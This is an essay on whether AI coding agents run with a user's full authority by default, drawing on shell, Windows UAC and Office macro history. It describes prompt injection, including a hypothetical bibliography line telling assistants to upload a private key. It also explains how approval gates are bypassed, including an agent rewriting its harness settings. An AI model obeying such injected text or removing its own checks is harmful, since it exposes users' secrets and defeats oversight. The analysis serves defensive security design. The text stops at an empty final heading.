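# Whether AI agents are following shells and macros toward default full user authority

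## What full user authority is, and when it counts as a default

A program has full user authority when it can do anything that the account of the person running it is allowed to do. On an ordinary computer, that includes reading and deleting the person's files, using the passwords and keys stored in the account, and reaching the network. A Unix shell, the program into which a user types commands, starts every command with this authority. Microsoft Office macros, which are small programs stored inside documents, long ran with it too. In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions on a computer and other software carries them out, and many agents now run in the same user accounts. Whether full authority is becoming their default depends partly on the facts and partly on how "full authority" and "default" are defined. A program that can delete every file but asks before deleting one has full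 authority if the term means what its account permits, but not if it means what the program can do without approval. A program that a user has told to stop asking also differs from one that never asked, because the user chose to remove the check.

### The operating system checks the account

An operating system decides whether to allow an action by checking which account the process (a running program) is acting under. It doesn't check who wrote the program or what the program is for. On Unix, each process has an effective user ID that determines its privileges. Bishop (1996), in *UNIX Security*, a tutorial for programmers, describes the ordinary case, in which a user called holly runs a file owned by a user called matt and the process has holly's ID. An owner can also mark a program to run with the owner's privileges, but those are still the privileges of an account.

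Suppose the file is a text formatter, which turns plain text into laid-out pages. It needs only to read Holly's thesis and write one new file. Her account also holds a private key, a secret file that lets her log in to other machines, with permissions that stop other users from reading it. Suppose the formatter also contains a few extra lines that open the key. The operating system compares the user ID of the process with the owner of the file and opens it because both are holly. A few more lines send the key to a distant server, which is allowed because Holly may make network connections. The pages come out as they should, so she has no reason to suspect anything.

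The permissions on the key kept out matt and every other account, as intended, but they don't distinguish between Holly and a program that Holly started. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a principal as the entity that receives authorizations and is accountable for their use. Here the principal is Holly, not the formatter. The formatter has ambient authority, which comes from who started the program rather than from a permission granted to it for the particular object.

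### Least privilege, confinement and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder's survey lists eight design principles (reprinted in Levchenko 2017, *Principles*), two of which rule out what happened to Holly. One is least privilege, which says that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". For the formatter, that would be permission to read one file and write another, with no network access. The survey recommends this mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, but also because it leaves fewer programs to audit when a question of misuse comes up.

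The other principle, fail-safe defaults, is that access should be absent unless somebody has granted it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965. They argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If somebody forgets to grant access that a program needs, the program fails and a user quickly notices. When a system instead lists what to forbid, a forgotten entry lets the access through, and perhaps nobody ever notices in normal use. They also point out that people will give some objects in a large system too little thought. Holly, for example, is unlikely to go through everything in her account before she formats a thesis.

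Least privilege would have protected the key, but the formatter has to read the thesis and so could still leak it. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) addresses this remaining danger. It describes a customer who runs a service that someone else owns and gives it only the data it needs. The service may still do its work badly, which at least leaves the customer with the faulty output as evidence. Or it may pass the customer's data to its owner, generally without leaving any sign. The confinement problem is how to constrain a program so that it cannot leak data this way.

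Confining a program turned out to be hard. Lampson lists obvious ways for data to get out, such as writing a file into the owner's directory or sending a message to another process, and some much less obvious ones. The service can encode data in the bill it sends, or speed up and slow down its use of the machine so that a second program watching the load can read a message bit by bit. Forbidding a program to call any other program would prevent leaks, but Lampson calls that rule quite impractical. His workable version requires any program that a confined program calls to be confined too, unless the customer trusts it. For the subtlest channels, he suggests that a customer may prefer to limit the leakage, since stopping it completely can take a lot of resources.

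In the note, Lampson describes confinement as a constraint that one can impose on a program when it runs, not a property of the program, so a user can confine the formatter without inspecting it or trusting its author. He also concedes that a program that works when free may stop working under confinement. This gives users a standing reason to loosen the limits. Lampson was concerned with leaks, but in a wider sense confinement covers any limit that the operating system or a remote service enforces regardless of what the program tries to do, including limits on what it may delete. The wider sense suits agents better because they can do harm by deleting data as well as by leaking it.

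The formatter in the earlier case is malicious, but a program without malicious code can do the same kind of damage if someone misdirects it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an example from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Staff had given Tymshare's compiler permission to write in its own directory, where it kept a file of usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and one user named the billing file. The user presumably had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the system let it write debugging output over the billing records, which were lost.

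Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler cannot refuse every file in another directory, because users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could check for the name of the billing file, but other files there were sensitive too, and somebody would have to extend the check whenever a new one appeared. Hardy blames the fact that the compiler runs with authority from two sources, the user who starts it and the licence, and cannot keep them apart. He proposes using capabilities, which are like unforgeable tickets that both name an object and permit its use. A user who wanted debugging output would hand over a ticket for the file, and users cannot hand over tickets they do not have. Capabilities would also have protected Holly, who would have given her formatter two tickets and none for the key.

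Hardy also mentions the problem that the formatter illustrates, which is that a user who runs a program yields authority to it. He calls this the tool of Trojan horses and a companion to the confused deputy. Agents can run into both this problem and the confused deputy.

### Agents and prompt injection

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven agent systems, defines an agent as a model and a harness, the software around the model. The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request such as "run this shell command" or "replace this line in that file". The harness runs the request, shows it to the user as an approval prompt, or refuses it. It then adds the result to the text that the model reads next, the model proposes another call, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. When the harness runs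 a command on the user's own machine, it starts a process, which carries the user's ID like any other process unless something confines it.

So far the agent is like the formatter, but they differ in what determines their behaviour. A formatter's author fixes its behaviour in advance, so a user who trusts the author can reasonably trust the program. An agent's behaviour also depends on what the model reads during the task, and much of that comes from strangers. In a prompt injection attack, text in a file, web page or tool result makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. If Holly asks an agent to format her thesis, and a bibliography she downloaded contains a line telling AI assistants to upload the private key first, the model may propose doing that. The attacker doesn't need access to Holly's machine, only a way to put text where an agent is likely to read it. *From Attack Surface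 to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) takes its account of the attack from a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues, who found that applications built on language models blur the line between data and instructions.

Hegelich and colleagues describe the agent as a confused deputy with two masters, the person who installed it and whatever document it last retrieved. The comparison is good but inexact. Hardy's compiler drew authority from both of its masters, while a downloaded bibliography brings none. It only names a target, and the agent acts on it with Holly's authority. The comparison does hold for the part of Hardy's story that destroyed the billing records, in which someone without access named the file and a program with access wrote to it.

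### Confinement and gates

One way to restrict such an agent is to confine it, for instance with a sandbox, an operating-system mechanism that limits a process to certain files and network destinations. If the sandbox excludes the folder with the private key, the agent cannot open the key, whatever instructions the bibliography contains and whatever Holly clicks. The other way is a gate, a check on each action by a person, a rule or a model. A gate can stop an action before it happens, but it does not reduce the authority of the process, so any action it allows runs with all of that authority.

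For example, an agent proposes to run a project's tests, and Holly approves because running tests seems harmless. But the test command runs whatever instructions the project's files contain, so if one of those files sends her key to a server, her approval covers that too. The gate checks only the text of the command, and the operating system allows the process to open her key file because it runs under her user ID. Hegelich and colleagues give a similar example for rule-based gates. The file-search command `find` looks safe enough to put on a list of permitted commands, but it has an option that runs any other program. They conclude that protection has to be applied where the system opens files, starts processes and makes connections, because a check on the tool call happens too early to detect these actions.

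A product can have one mechanism without the other. When Barbaste and colleagues examined the versions current in July 2026, Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, had both a choice of approval modes and a sandbox for commands. Mistral Vibe, from the French company Mistral AI, had an elaborate gate, with settings for each tool, patterns for sensitive files, saved rules and an approval prompt, but no operating-system sandbox. Hermes, from Nous Research, refuses a dozen or so catastrophic commands, such as erasing the whole disk, even after the user has switched approvals off. It reads that switch only at startup, so that injected text cannot change it during a task. The precaution is sensible because gates in general are vulnerable to tampering. The harness usually runs in the same account as the commands it checks, so an agent that can rewrite the harness's settings can remove the gate. When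 Hermes runs on the user's own machine, it has no further barrier to stop commands that get past the gate.

Gates are old too, and the 1975 glossary has an entry for a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is needed. Saltzer and Schroeder claim only that such a rule discourages abuse. An approval prompt fits the description well. Their principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, and they advise scepticism towards any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Agents now offer such a scheme in the allow rule, which a user saves so that matching commands run without a prompt. Holly may save the rule while the test files are harmless, and it will still apply after somebody has changed them.

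Confinement also has limits. Inside a sandbox, the agent still has ambient authority over everything the sandbox contains, as Hegelich and colleagues note of containers, a common form of sandbox. If the project folder holds a password, the agent can read it. An agent whose model runs on a company's servers also needs at least one network connection to work, and that connection, a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense, could in principle carry data out. Confinement still narrows the worst case. With a gate alone, one bad approval could let the agent do everything that Holly can do.

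### Three questions for every case

Because authority, gates and habits can all differ, it helps to put the same three questions to each kind of program:

1. What could the program do as installed?
2. What may it do as installed without asking the user?
3. What do users allow it after some months?

"As installed" means what a new user gets without changing a setting, which is also what "default" means. The question about later months is about practice. Users save allow rules, turn on auto-approve settings that let actions run without a prompt, or choose a bypass mode that skips all approval prompts, but none of this changes what the next new user gets. Here are the answers for Holly's formatter and two invented agents.

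| Program | Could do as installed | May do without asking | After some months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text formatter | Anything Holly can | Anything Holly can | Nothing left to allow |
| Agent with approval prompts and no sandbox | Anything Holly can | Read files in the project | Whatever her saved rules cover, possibly everything |
| Agent in a sandbox, without prompts | Read and change one project folder | The same | The same, unless she widens or removes the sandbox |

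The agent with prompts has full user authority by default in the sense that only the gate stands between it and the whole account. Unlike the formatter, it does not use that authority unasked by default. Much of the disagreement about agents comes from confusing these two senses of "default". For example, Hegelich and colleagues write that coding agents "routinely invert" the principle of fail-safe defaults because, once installed, they inherit authority over files, credentials and the network. This claim is about what agents could do and does not establish what they do unasked. It also comes from a preprint that proposes its own defence system, and Hegelich and colleagues add that they do not think every existing harness has all of these weaknesses.

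The evidence for the three answers is also uneven. Documentation and source code can establish what a program could do and when it asks for permission, but only records of use show what users allow after some months, and vendors hold most of those records. There is reason to expect users to allow more over time. Bishop warned programmers in 1996 that users will try to evade or weaken a security mechanism that is too cumbersome, and a prompt that interrupts every few minutes could well be one. The defaults also change, so any answer about an agent needs a date. Barbaste and colleagues had examined eight of their eleven systems in April 2026, and by July they had to make substantive revisions to three of their general observations.

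## The Unix shell and the Windows administrator account

Unix and Windows both traditionally let a program do almost anything the user who started it could do, but Windows users typically had more authority. Unix keeps a separate account, called root, for managing the machine, and ordinary users do their daily work without its powers. On home computers running Windows XP, the everyday account was usually an administrator account, so any program its owner started could alter the operating system as well as the owner's documents. Microsoft began to restrict this administrator access with Windows Vista, which reached consumers in January 2007. On Unix, a script that a user starts from the shell still has all of that user's permissions.

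### How a shell passes on the user's identity

When Holly logs in, the system starts a shell and gives it her user ID. Suppose she downloads `install.sh`, a script (a text file of shell commands), and types `sh install.sh`. The following steps happen:

1. The shell searches a list of directories for a program called `sh` and finds it.
2. The shell calls `fork`, which asks the operating system to copy the running process. The copy has the same user ID and working directory. It also has the same environment variables, which are named pieces of text that hold settings and sometimes passwords.
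3. The copy calls `exec`, which replaces the program inside the process with `sh`. The process normally keeps Holly's ID.
4. The original shell waits for the new process to end and then lets Holly type another command.

The new process gets Holly's user ID at `fork` and keeps it through `exec`. Nobody decides how much authority `install.sh` should have. The script is a list of commands, so the new shell repeats the same steps for most of them, and each process it starts also has Holly's ID. Windows works similarly. It gives each process an access token, which records the user's identity and rights, and child processes inherit their parent's token, according to Microsoft's *How User Account Control works*.

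Unix has a permission that marks a file as executable, and browsers normally leave it off downloaded files. This doesn't stop `install.sh` from running, because Holly runs it with `sh`, which only needs to read the script. Many software projects tell users to feed the download straight into a shell without saving it to a file.

Like the text formatter, the script can read, change or delete anything in Holly's home directory and send it over the network. Besides her thesis and her private key, the directory usually holds her browser's login cookies and the access keys that command-line tools save in their settings files. The script can also add a line to her shell's startup file so that it keeps running after she deletes the original download. It can't replace system programs or read files that other users have closed to her, because that requires root access.

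On a machine that Holly manages herself, even this protection is weak. She gets root's powers by typing her password into a command called `sudo`. The script can put a fake `sudo` in a directory that her shell searches before the one containing the real `sudo`, so that she runs the fake one the next time she uses the command.

### Why limits on shells stayed optional

A restricted shell blocks some actions that an ordinary shell allows. In Bash, the usual shell on Linux, restricted mode stops the user from changing directory, changing the list of directories searched for programs, running a program by its full path, or redirecting output to a file. An administrator fills one directory with permitted programs, and the user can run only those. But the shell enforces these rules, not the operating system, so they hold only if no permitted program offers a way around them. If the text editor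 `vi` is permitted, for example, the user can open an unrestricted shell from inside it.

When a restricted shell runs a command that turns out to be a script, Bash turns off the restrictions in the shell that executes it, as its manual explains. This lets an administrator offer users a few trusted scripts that need the full shell, but a restricted shell gives no protection if Holly distrusts the script itself.

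The `chroot` call changes which directory a process treats as the top of the file system, and the operating system then prevents the process from naming files outside it. Whoever sets this up must copy in every program and library the process will need. That is reasonable for a file server that does one job from one folder for years, but less so for Holly's scripts, which use whatever tools are on the machine and work on files from all over her account. `chroot` also doesn't restrict network access, and a process with root's powers can escape it. Traditionally only root could make the call, so ordinary users couldn't use it to confine their own scripts.

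Later mechanisms removed some of these obstacles. Linux gained seccomp in 2005, which originally limited a process to little more than reading and writing files it already had open. OpenBSD, a security-focused Unix system, added `pledge`, which lets a program declare the kinds of operation it will need and give up the rest. Landlock, in Linux since 2021, lets an ordinary process restrict its own access to files without root's help. These tools work well when the person who sets the limits knows what the program needs to do. A browser's developer knows that the part that draws pages has no need to open Holly's thesis, but a shell's developer knows almost nothing about what users will need the shell to do. OpenBSD's own shell does use `pledge`, but it keeps the right to start other programs, and those start without its restrictions.

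Containers combine several mechanisms to give a group of processes its own file system, its own list of running processes and usually its own network address. Companies now routinely run servers in them. A container starts without access to Holly's files, which is the safer default, so she has to share her photo folder with it before a script inside can sort her photographs. If the next script looks for duplicate files across her whole account, she has to share the whole account, and the container then protects only the rest of the machine, which holds very little that she cares about.

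In all these cases, nobody knows a shell's next task in advance. In one evening Holly might format her thesis, back up her account to a distant server, delete old drafts, and log in to another machine with her private key. A limit set beforehand would have to let the shell read everything in her account, delete files, use the network and use her key, which leaves almost nothing to forbid. Any tighter limit would stop her from doing something she has good reason to do.

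The shell could instead set a new limit for each command Holly runs. The command often names the files it will use, so the shell could grant access to those alone, much as Hardy's capabilities would. But programs also open libraries, settings and temporary files that the command doesn't mention, and scripts work out file names as they run. Someone would have to describe all these needs, and for a five-line script the description could easily be longer than the script. This extra work is a reason against confinement by default, but it doesn't show that such confinement is impossible.

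Android and iOS suggest that a system can confine each app by default under other conditions. They did so before there were many old apps to break, and they give most users no general-purpose shell. Apple has moved some way in the same direction on the desktop. Since 2019, macOS has asked the user before an application reads the Documents folder. But it treats a command typed in a terminal window as part of the terminal application, so once the user has approved the terminal, later scripts run there get the same access without another prompt.

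### How Vista split the administrator's token

Windows distinguished standard users from administrators long before Vista, but few people benefited in practice. In *Inside Windows Vista User Account Control*, Russinovich, one of Microsoft's leading Windows engineers, describes how the setup process steered people towards administrator accounts and how developers assumed that their programs could change any file or setting. Programs run from these accounts had a great deal of power. In its criteria for deciding which Windows flaws to fix, Microsoft treats administrators as trusted because they can switch off security features and remove security updates.

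TechNet Magazine's *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control* says that using Windows XP as a standard user, without administrator rights, could be "extremely painful", and gives the example of a traveller who can't change the time zone. XP used a single permission for changing the time zone and the clock, although only the clock matters for security. According to Russinovich, this alone kept some companies from taking administrator rights away from travelling staff. Users needed administrator accounts because their programs did, and developers could write such programs because nearly all their users had administrator accounts.

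Microsoft responded in Vista with User Account Control (UAC), a group of changes of which the consent prompt is the most visible. When an administrator logs on, Windows creates two tokens, one with full rights and one with reduced rights. The reduced token keeps only five minor privileges, such as shutting down the computer, and Windows marks its administrator groups so that membership can deny access but not grant it. If Windows deleted those groups instead, a program with the reduced token could open a file that denied access to administrators but allowed another group to which the user belonged, even though a program with the full token could not.

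Programs then start with the reduced token. A program's manifest, a small file of information about the program, can specify that it needs more rights. Windows also checks for signs of an older installer, such as the word "setup" in the file name. In either case, Windows dims the screen, switches to a separate desktop where ordinary programs can't draw a fake message, and prompts the user for consent. If the user agrees, the program runs with administrator rights, which Microsoft calls elevation. Someone with a standard account has to enter an administrator's password or other credentials instead.

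Many old programs would have failed with the reduced token, often for trivial reasons such as saving their settings in a system folder. Vista redirected those writes to a private copy in the user's area, and the program carried on as if the original write had succeeded. When a program refused to run unless the user was an administrator, Windows could falsely report that they were. These workarounds let people use existing software under the new default while its developers updated it.

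### What the prompts did to users and to developers

Microsoft published its own figures on Vista's prompts in *User Account Control*, an October 2008 post on its Engineering Windows 7 blog by Fathi, the vice president in charge of the core of the operating system. In Vista's first months, users saw at least one prompt in 50% of sessions, with a session defined as the time from logon to logoff or 24 hours. The prompts came from 775,312 different programs, counting an installer separately from the program it installs. By August 2008, the number of programs and tasks causing prompts had fallen 78% to 168,149. With Service Pack 1, Vista's first major update, the share of sessions with a prompt fell to 33%.

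Fathi credits much of this to developers who changed their software so that it no longer needed administrator rights. The figures support him, though they don't measure these changes directly. They come from customers who volunteered to send data, and some programs may have dropped out of the count because people stopped using them. Fathi also notes that people install less software as a machine gets older, which would reduce the number of prompts even if developers changed nothing. However, Vista was gaining users, which should have increased the number of programs counted.

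Windows components accounted for 17 of the 50 most frequent causes of prompts in the original Vista and 29 in Service Pack 1. Microsoft had reduced some of its own prompts in the meantime, so Fathi attributes the rise to other companies reducing theirs faster. Windows still produced about 40% of all prompts.

Consumers with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in Vista and 91% in Service Pack 1, and Fathi worried that they were answering out of habit. The approval rate alone can't show this, because most prompts follow something the user has just done, such as starting an installer, and a careful person would approve most of them too. A laboratory study gives better evidence. Only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they had seen a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one. Office's macro warnings and coding agents' approval prompts also depend on users who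 may have stopped reading them.

When Microsoft tested clearer wording for Windows 7, 83% of participants could explain the prompt in detail, a large improvement. Fathi doesn't report whether they also became better at refusing harmful requests.

UAC could lead developers to change their software even though it taught many users to approve prompts without reading them. A prompt that nobody reads is useless as a check on malware, but it still interrupts and irritates every user of a program, and the developer can avoid this by writing a program that doesn't need administrator rights. Developers also didn't have to wait for complaints, since their programs now started without those rights on every machine where UAC was on, even for administrators. This new default mattered at least as much as the prompt in getting software changed.

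### Windows 7 and the security boundary

Microsoft relaxed the prompts in Windows 7. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC) quick update* explains that, by default, Windows would now ask when programs tried to make changes to the computer but not when users changed Windows settings themselves. Microsoft claimed that users would see prompts 29% less often, according to Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims*. Part of the reduction came from letting standard users do more, such as refresh the computer's network address. Much of the rest came from auto-elevation, which gives many Windows components administrator rights without a prompt.

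According to Russinovich's *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control*, Windows auto-elevates a component only if it carries the signature used for Windows code, it sits in a folder that standard users can't change, and Microsoft has selected it for auto-elevation. Microsoft left out the command prompt because it can run any script, and a developer could have used it to get administrator rights without noticing.

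Since the Vista test versions, users had asked for a way to add their own programs to the list, in effect an allow rule, so that programs they used every day would stop interrupting them. Microsoft refused, although Russinovich grants that some of these programs may have had good reason to need administrator rights. He argues that with such an option, developers would have avoided fixing their code and might have had their installers add the program to the list. The refusal kept pressure on developers to fix their code, but it inconvenienced users who had no say in how their software worked.

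The relaxation also made the prompt easier to avoid. Several people pointed out that a program with standard rights could insert code into Explorer, the Windows file manager, and gain administrator rights through auto-elevation. Whether this counted as a security flaw depended on whether Microsoft had promised a security boundary, which Russinovich describes as an impermeable barrier between programs with standard rights and programs with administrator rights. Early in Vista's design, Microsoft wanted UAC to be such a boundary, but it dropped the goal because it would have made Windows harder to use and broken too many applications. Russinovich wrote in February 2007 that UAC elevations did not define new security boundaries, according to Microsoft's *Very informative UAC blog post from Mark Russinovich*.

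His examples show why the prompt couldn't serve as a boundary. Malware already running in the account can wait for the user to start an unsigned installer and replace the file with its own. The prompt shows the file name the user expects, so even a careful person has no reason to refuse. Malware can also register an add-on in the user's settings. Programs with administrator rights use the same settings, so one of them then loads the add-on.

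People at Microsoft described the purpose of the prompt differently. Fathi says UAC tells users about system-level changes, which exposes malware before it can harm the system. Russinovich writes that the main purpose of elevation is convenience. He argues that if people had to switch accounts for each administrative task, most would switch once and stay in the administrator account, and developers would not have to write software for standard users. The 2008 figures fit Russinovich's explanation better because they show far more change in software than attention from users.

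With UAC, Vista took administrator authority away from everyday programs but left them the user's full authority, roughly as Unix had always done. Russinovich says that malware with standard rights can still steal or delete all of the user's data and start itself again at every logon. If Holly ran her malicious text formatter on Vista, it would need her consent to turn off the firewall, but it could send away her private key without asking.

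### Administrator protection in Windows 11

Microsoft has since built a stricter version of UAC, described in its *Administrator protection* (2026). A user signs in with reduced rights only and, when a program needs more, has to confirm their identity through Windows Hello, which accepts a PIN, a fingerprint or a face. Windows then creates an administrator token from a hidden account, gives it to the program, and destroys the token when the program ends. Because the hidden account has its own settings, an add-on that malware plants in the user's settings no longer loads with administrator rights. The feature also removes auto-elevation, so the prompts Microsoft dropped in Windows 7 return for anyone who turns it on.

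Few people are likely to have turned the feature on. In March, Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7965 (Dev Channel)* (2026) announced that it was "being re-enabled" in test versions, off by default. The general rollout began with the update documented in Microsoft's *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026), and the feature was again off by default. It stays off in version 26H2, the annual update of autumn 2026, as Mynavi News' *Windows 11 26H2で何が変わる* (2026) reported in early October. Companies can turn it on through their management tools, but the switch meant for other customers was still in testing. New users therefore still get UAC.

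Microsoft says in its August notes that Administrator protection is "not classified as a formal security boundary". Some descriptions of the feature claim more. Brink's tutorial, *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11*, repeats the August wording but also calls the feature a new security boundary, with a commitment to fix any reported bugs.

Old software is again an obstacle. In May 2025, before the rollout, Microsoft published guidance on what developers would have to change to avoid breakages. In the discussion below Brink's tutorial, users reported that software from AMD, Logitech and Intel prompted them for administrator rights as soon as they signed in. A few wrote that Windows had turned the feature on without their permission, and at least two of them switched back. Nobody has verified these posts, but they resemble the complaints about Vista.

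Administrator protection also leaves the user's own files within reach of every ordinary program the user starts. The same August update added process isolation for Microsoft Execution Containers, which can limit this access. Windows itself restricts what a program in a container can access, including files, the network and the screen, according to a policy. Microsoft gives coding agents and model-written code as examples of what to run in these containers.

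## Office macros, from automatic execution to the 2022 block

Office macros ran with the same authority as a script started from a shell, but a user could start one without knowing it. People usually write macros to automate repetitive jobs, such as numbering footnotes or updating a spreadsheet. In 1995, Microsoft Word ran certain macros as soon as someone opened the document that held them. Microsoft then tried several warnings and restrictions, and in 2022 it removed the button that let people run macros in files from the internet with one click.

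### How opening a document started a program

Word had its own programming language, WordBasic, which Microsoft later replaced with Visual Basic for Applications (VBA). Sarah Gordon of the antivirus company Command Software Systems explained the danger of Word macros in the journal Virus Bulletin (1995). Whenever Word opened a document, it looked for a macro named AutoOpen and ran it if there was one, without asking or telling the user. The feature had legitimate uses, such as setting up the working environment a document needed.

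Suppose Holly receives a thesis template with an AutoOpen macro. When she double-clicks the file, Windows starts Word under her account, and Word runs the macro. If the macro opens her private key, Windows allows it, as it would for any program she started. Word could have set its own limits, since it interprets every instruction in the macro, but Gordon wrote that it had "no concept of privilege". Microsoft wrote in a 2003 security bulletin that macros "can take any action that the user can take", including reformatting the hard disk and changing Word's security settings.

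A shell requires Holly to type a command, so she knows she is running a program, but when she opens a document, she may intend only to read it. People also had good reason to share documents, and the files carried their macros with them.

### Concept and Melissa

The first macro virus to spread widely was Concept, which somebody released in July 1995, according to a virus survey by the National Computer Security Association, NCSA (1997). Gordon's analysis shows how little it needed in order to spread:

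1. A user opens an infected document, and Word runs its AutoOpen macro.
2. The macro checks whether Word already has a macro called PayLoad or one called FileSaveAs. If it does, the virus stops.
3. Otherwise, the virus copies four macros into `NORMAL.DOT`, the template that Word uses for new documents unless the user picks another.
4. One of the four takes over the Save As command. Every document that the user saves this way then gets a copy of the virus.

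Concept did little direct damage, although it sometimes stopped people from saving their work. Its PayLoad macro never ran and contained only a remark, "That's enough to prove my point". Gordon pointed out that a trivial change would make it run and do almost anything. The virus also infected Macintosh computers because it depended on Word, not on the operating system.

Virus Bulletin's prevalence tables (1996) ranked Concept second among all viruses in December 1995, with 10.5% of reported incidents. By July 1996 it was first, with 14.2% (September issue). Surveys of large organisations gave higher figures. *Costly Computer Gremlins Sneak Back*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that in January and February 1996 the virus reached more than a third of the sites NCSA surveyed.

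A year later, NCSA interviewed the people responsible for handling viruses at 300 sites, chosen from lists of sites with 500 or more PCs. It reported that Concept had infected 49% of the sites and that macro viruses made up 80% of infections. The 49% is probably too high, because it seems to combine the 34% of respondents who named Concept in NCSA's detailed table with another 15% who mentioned only a Word macro virus. NCSA also warned that respondents' estimates could be wrong by as much as 50% in some cases. The sponsors included antivirus companies and Microsoft. Still, both sets of figures show that a new kind of virus became the most common one within about a year.

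Melissa spread much faster. It appeared on Friday 26 March 1999 as a Word document attached to an email, with a message saying it was the document the recipient had asked for. CERT (1999), a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, reported that when someone opened the document with macros enabled, the virus lowered Word's macro security setting so that later macros would run without a warning. It then mailed itself to the first 50 entries in every Outlook address book the user could read, and infected the Normal template.

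Many of those entries were mailing lists, because several email programs kept lists at the top of the address book, according to *Special case* (1999), an excerpt from a later survey of virus prevalence. By Monday 29 March, Melissa had reached more than 100,000 computers. CERT had first-hand reports from more than 300 organisations, one of which received 32,000 copies in 45 minutes. Melissa could also send out a victim's documents, because it infected new files and might then attach one to its emails.

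Word 97 already warned users about macros, so Melissa could normally run only if they opened the attachment and allowed its macros. Enough people did so to overload mail systems. In unpatched copies of Word 97, the virus could also run from an infected template without a warning. Once running, it could change Word's security setting because the user could change it and the macro had the user's authority. An AI agent's permission gates can have the same weakness if the agent runs with the user's authority.

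### Warnings, signatures and the Enable Content button

Microsoft's defaults didn't become steadily stricter. The table shows what happened when a new user opened a file from the internet that contained an unsigned macro.

| Version | What a new user got |
|---|---|
| Word before the built-in warning | AutoOpen ran without a prompt |
| Word 97 | A prompt to enable or disable macros |
| Office 2000 | Either a prompt or no macros; accounts differ |
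| Office 2003 | No macros and no prompt, on one account |
| Later versions, until the 2022 change | Macros off, with an Enable Content button |
| Office for Windows after the 2022 change | Macros off, with no button to enable them |

After Concept, Microsoft offered a free tool called ScanProt for existing versions of Word. According to an archived Microsoft Q&A, the tool removed only Concept, but it also installed macros that warned about other documents containing macros. Users had to know about the tool and install it, so the default stayed the same for everyone else.

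Word 97 included the warning and turned it on by default. The text, preserved in Microsoft's support article *WD97*, told users to click Enable Macros if they were sure the document came from a trusted source, and Disable Macros if they were not. Users had little basis for deciding, because an infected document could come from a colleague who didn't know it was infected, and the warning appeared for harmless macros too. In another archived support page, Microsoft told a user who wanted Word to stop prompting "all the time" which box to clear, but advised against clearing it.

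Office 2000 added digital signatures, which identify a macro's publisher and show whether the macro has changed since it was signed. Users could choose among three security levels. High ran signed macros from sources the user trusted and silently ignored unsigned ones, Medium prompted the user as Word 97 had, and Low ran everything. A company could prevent employees from changing the level or the list of trusted sources, as Microsoft's *Using Signed Office VBA Projects* explains.

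O'Reilly's *Office 2000 Security* gives the default macro security level in Office 2000 as High, while Better Solutions, a reference site for Office users, gives Medium for Office 2000 and High for Office 2003. Both could be right about Office 2000 if Microsoft chose different defaults for different applications, since each application had its own setting.

The High level was stricter than the 2022 block in one way, because it blocked unsigned macros even if they came from a colleague. It was also inconvenient. If Holly's supervisor wrote a macro to check references but didn't sign it, the macro wouldn't run and Holly would get no prompt. In Office 2003, according to Microsoft's published definitions, she could install it in a trusted location or have someone sign it. Otherwise she would have to lower the level, which would reduce her protection against every other document.

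Later versions turned macros off but showed a bar with an Enable Content button. Holly could now run her supervisor's macro without changing the setting for other files. Once she clicked the button, Office treated the file as a Trusted Document and ran its macros from then on without prompting her, so the click worked much like an agent's allow rule. The button made macros easier to use safely, but it also let a stranger's macro run after one click from her. Microsoft's guide to the 2022 change, *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, describes this older default as only "partially protected".

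Office 2010 added Protected View, a sandbox in which people could read a document while its macros stayed off. The user could leave the sandbox with a click, so attackers put instructions for doing so in the document itself. Sophos' *That didn't last* describes how they explained which button to press, often with an arrow pointing at it, and gave a plausible reason for pressing it. Someone who wanted to read what looked like an invoice had a motive to follow the instructions.

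### The 2016 policy left the default alone

Microsoft had most of the eventual solution by March 2016. Its *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection* (2016) announced a policy that administrators could use to block macros in Word, Excel and PowerPoint files from the internet. Employees who left Protected View could not enable the blocked macros from inside the document.

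The same post reported that 98% of the threats aimed at Office used macros. The figure counted detections by a Microsoft service that scanned companies' email, and these were not necessarily successful infections. Although the figure gave Microsoft a strong reason to turn the policy on for everyone, the company left it to administrators, so a new user whose company did nothing still got the Enable Content button.

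People without an administrator had the most trouble using the policy. Sophos' *Office macro security* says the setting is simple to turn on in principle but awkward in practice, especially for home users and small firms. Microsoft's guide says policies work with its enterprise subscription to Office but not with the version sold to smaller businesses.

Before Microsoft's 2022 block, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Restricting Microsoft Office Macros* (2021) advised that it was "not realistic" to rely on users to make the right security decision every time. Where staff had to approve macros case by case, it recommended further measures, including blocking macros in files from the internet.

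### Announcement, pause and resumption

Kellie Eickmeyer, a principal product manager at Microsoft, announced the new default on 7 February 2022 in *Helping users stay safe* (2022). It would apply to VBA macros from the internet in Access, Excel, PowerPoint, Visio and Word. People on the preview channel, who receive new versions early, began getting it on 12 April.

In early July, Microsoft withdrew the change from the Current Channel, the main channel for subscribers who get updates promptly. Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* (2022) reported that Microsoft cited feedback and promised another update when it was ready to release the change again. On 20 July, Microsoft announced that it was resuming the rollout after reviewing customers' comments and revising its instructions for users and administrators. The announcement mentions no change to the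 block itself.

Microsoft restarted the rollout on 27 July. Companies on slower update schedules got the block in October 2022 or January 2023, and Microsoft extended it to Publisher in February 2023 and Project in August 2024. The block never applied to Office on Macs, phones and tablets, or the web.

### How the 2022 block works

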